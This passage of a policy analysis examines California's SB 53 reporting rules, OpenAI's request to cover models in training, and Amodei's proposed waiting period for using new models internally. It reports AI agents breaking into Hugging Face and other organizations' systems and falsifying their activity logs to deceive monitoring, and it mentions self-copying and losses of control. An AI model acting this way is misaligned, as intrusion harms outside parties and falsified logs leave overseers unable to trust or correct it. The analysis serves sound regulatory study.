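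No company gave a legal date as its reason for any of these decisions. The Commission's new power to fine companies may have made OpenAI more cautious in August, but OpenAI cited the break-in. Anthropic's six weeks, counted from the announcement, run past 1 January 2027, when New York's law and part of the Illinois law take effect. The overlap is probably a coincidence, since neither law controls when a lab may start training. Incidents, test results and worries about the pace of progress explain the decisions better than legal dates.

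### Why the July incident fell outside SB 53

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators the company had let in.

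Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and none was reported. The closest fit is the rule on models that deceive their developer's monitoring, because OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills, so the exclusion may not have applied. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, a condition vague enough that a company and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether it was met.

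Because OpenAI had no duty to report, it could decide what outsiders examined. The review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research covered 18 days, although the company had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

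State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Nobody can test his claim, but an auditor might have found problems in OpenAI's test environment before July. SB 53's effective date made no difference in this case, because the law had been in force for months and its reporting duty did not cover the break-in.

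### OpenAI's request to cover models in training

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web, no other major lab had asked for changes to the law. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, possibly too late for lawmakers to act on it that year.

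OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Its request may reflect what it learned from the incident, but the request also let OpenAI propose the definition lawmakers would start from. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who often criticizes OpenAI, welcomed the proposal because many policymakers still do not realize that a model can be dangerous before release.

Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to tell the state about the attack on Hugging Face. But the definition is narrow. It might exclude a model that deceives its developer's monitors or copies itself to another of the developer's own servers, because neither act threatens anyone else's data, even though these may be the early warnings a regulator needs most.

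A broader definition would produce more reports. If each of the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit had required a report, many of OpenAI's reports would probably have been about minor cases. The state could limit full reports, due within 15 days, to serious incidents and ask for a monthly list of small ones.

A reporting duty can also discourage a lab from looking for incidents, since it only has to report the ones it finds. OpenAI's proposal partly solves this by also requiring monitoring. The law would still need a minimum standard for monitoring, because otherwise the lab with the weakest system would report the fewest incidents.

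### Amodei's proposed waiting period

In November, Amodei proposed several duties triggered by events inside a lab. A company would have to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

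The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models that then do the same. Employees could presumably use the time to test the new model and fix its safeguards. A 60-day wait would be long enough to run existing capability tests, which took an assumed 42 days in the planning example for SB 53, but not to build a new test, which took 180 days.

Waiting to use a new model slows research less than the length of the wait suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do as much as they could in 50 days with the new one, so they lose 10 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 30 days. The rule therefore slows research most when a new model is a big improvement, which is also when extra testing matters most.

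These losses add up over several models. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement does not make the forecast much more reliable.

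Amodei wants to gain a year or two for safety work, but these estimates suggest that the initial waiting period would provide a few months at most. Lifland supports the idea but would make the period longer. He would also limit the computing power that labs can use for AI research, and thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years and an agreement with China. Mowshowitz raises a more basic objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that Amodei hardly supports his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

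### The cost of tying duties to events

A required wait before a lab can use a new model for research is more of a burden when the lab releases models more often. If a lab develops a significantly better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves it 76 days to use each one for research before the next arrives. A 60-day wait leaves 30 days, and with a 90-day wait the lab would always work one model behind. A lab in a country without the rule could use its best model immediately, so the rule would favor foreign competitors unless their governments adopted a similar one.

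Someone also has to decide when the event has happened. Under Amodei's proposal, the wait applies to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a lab could avoid it by releasing several small improvements internally instead of one large one. Lifland's estimate generously assumes the wait applies to every improvement, however small. Anthropic's experience with the RSP suggests the boundary will be difficult to draw, since its experts were often unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, even though they wrote the thresholds and had full access to the model.

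An agency could settle these disputes, but it would need staff who understand the models and can decide quickly. If it took 30 days to rule on whether a model was a significant improvement, the lab would lose a month even if the model wasn't one. The state could instead delay every new internal model unless the lab shows that the improvement is small. That would be easier to enforce but would hold up more harmless work.

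Event-triggered duties have a big advantage over yearly or quarterly deadlines because they apply when the risk appears. A lab that starts using a powerful model the day after it sends a quarterly risk summary under SB 53 may not have to mention the model for almost 90 days, and by then the model could have done a lot of work on its successor. A duty to assess the model before its first internal use would close that gap.

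Anthropic found a similar problem with fixed intervals in its own policy. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy required a round of tests every three months. The company later concluded that this schedule made its teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and said the extra time had produced better results. Some of its tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

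In October 2024, Anthropic changed its rule to require a full assessment when a model's effective computing power, which includes gains from better methods, had grown fourfold, or after six months of smaller improvements. Lawmakers could combine capability triggers and time limits in the same way, by requiring a risk assessment before a lab first uses a much stronger model internally and another at least every six months, in case a series of small changes never triggers the first.
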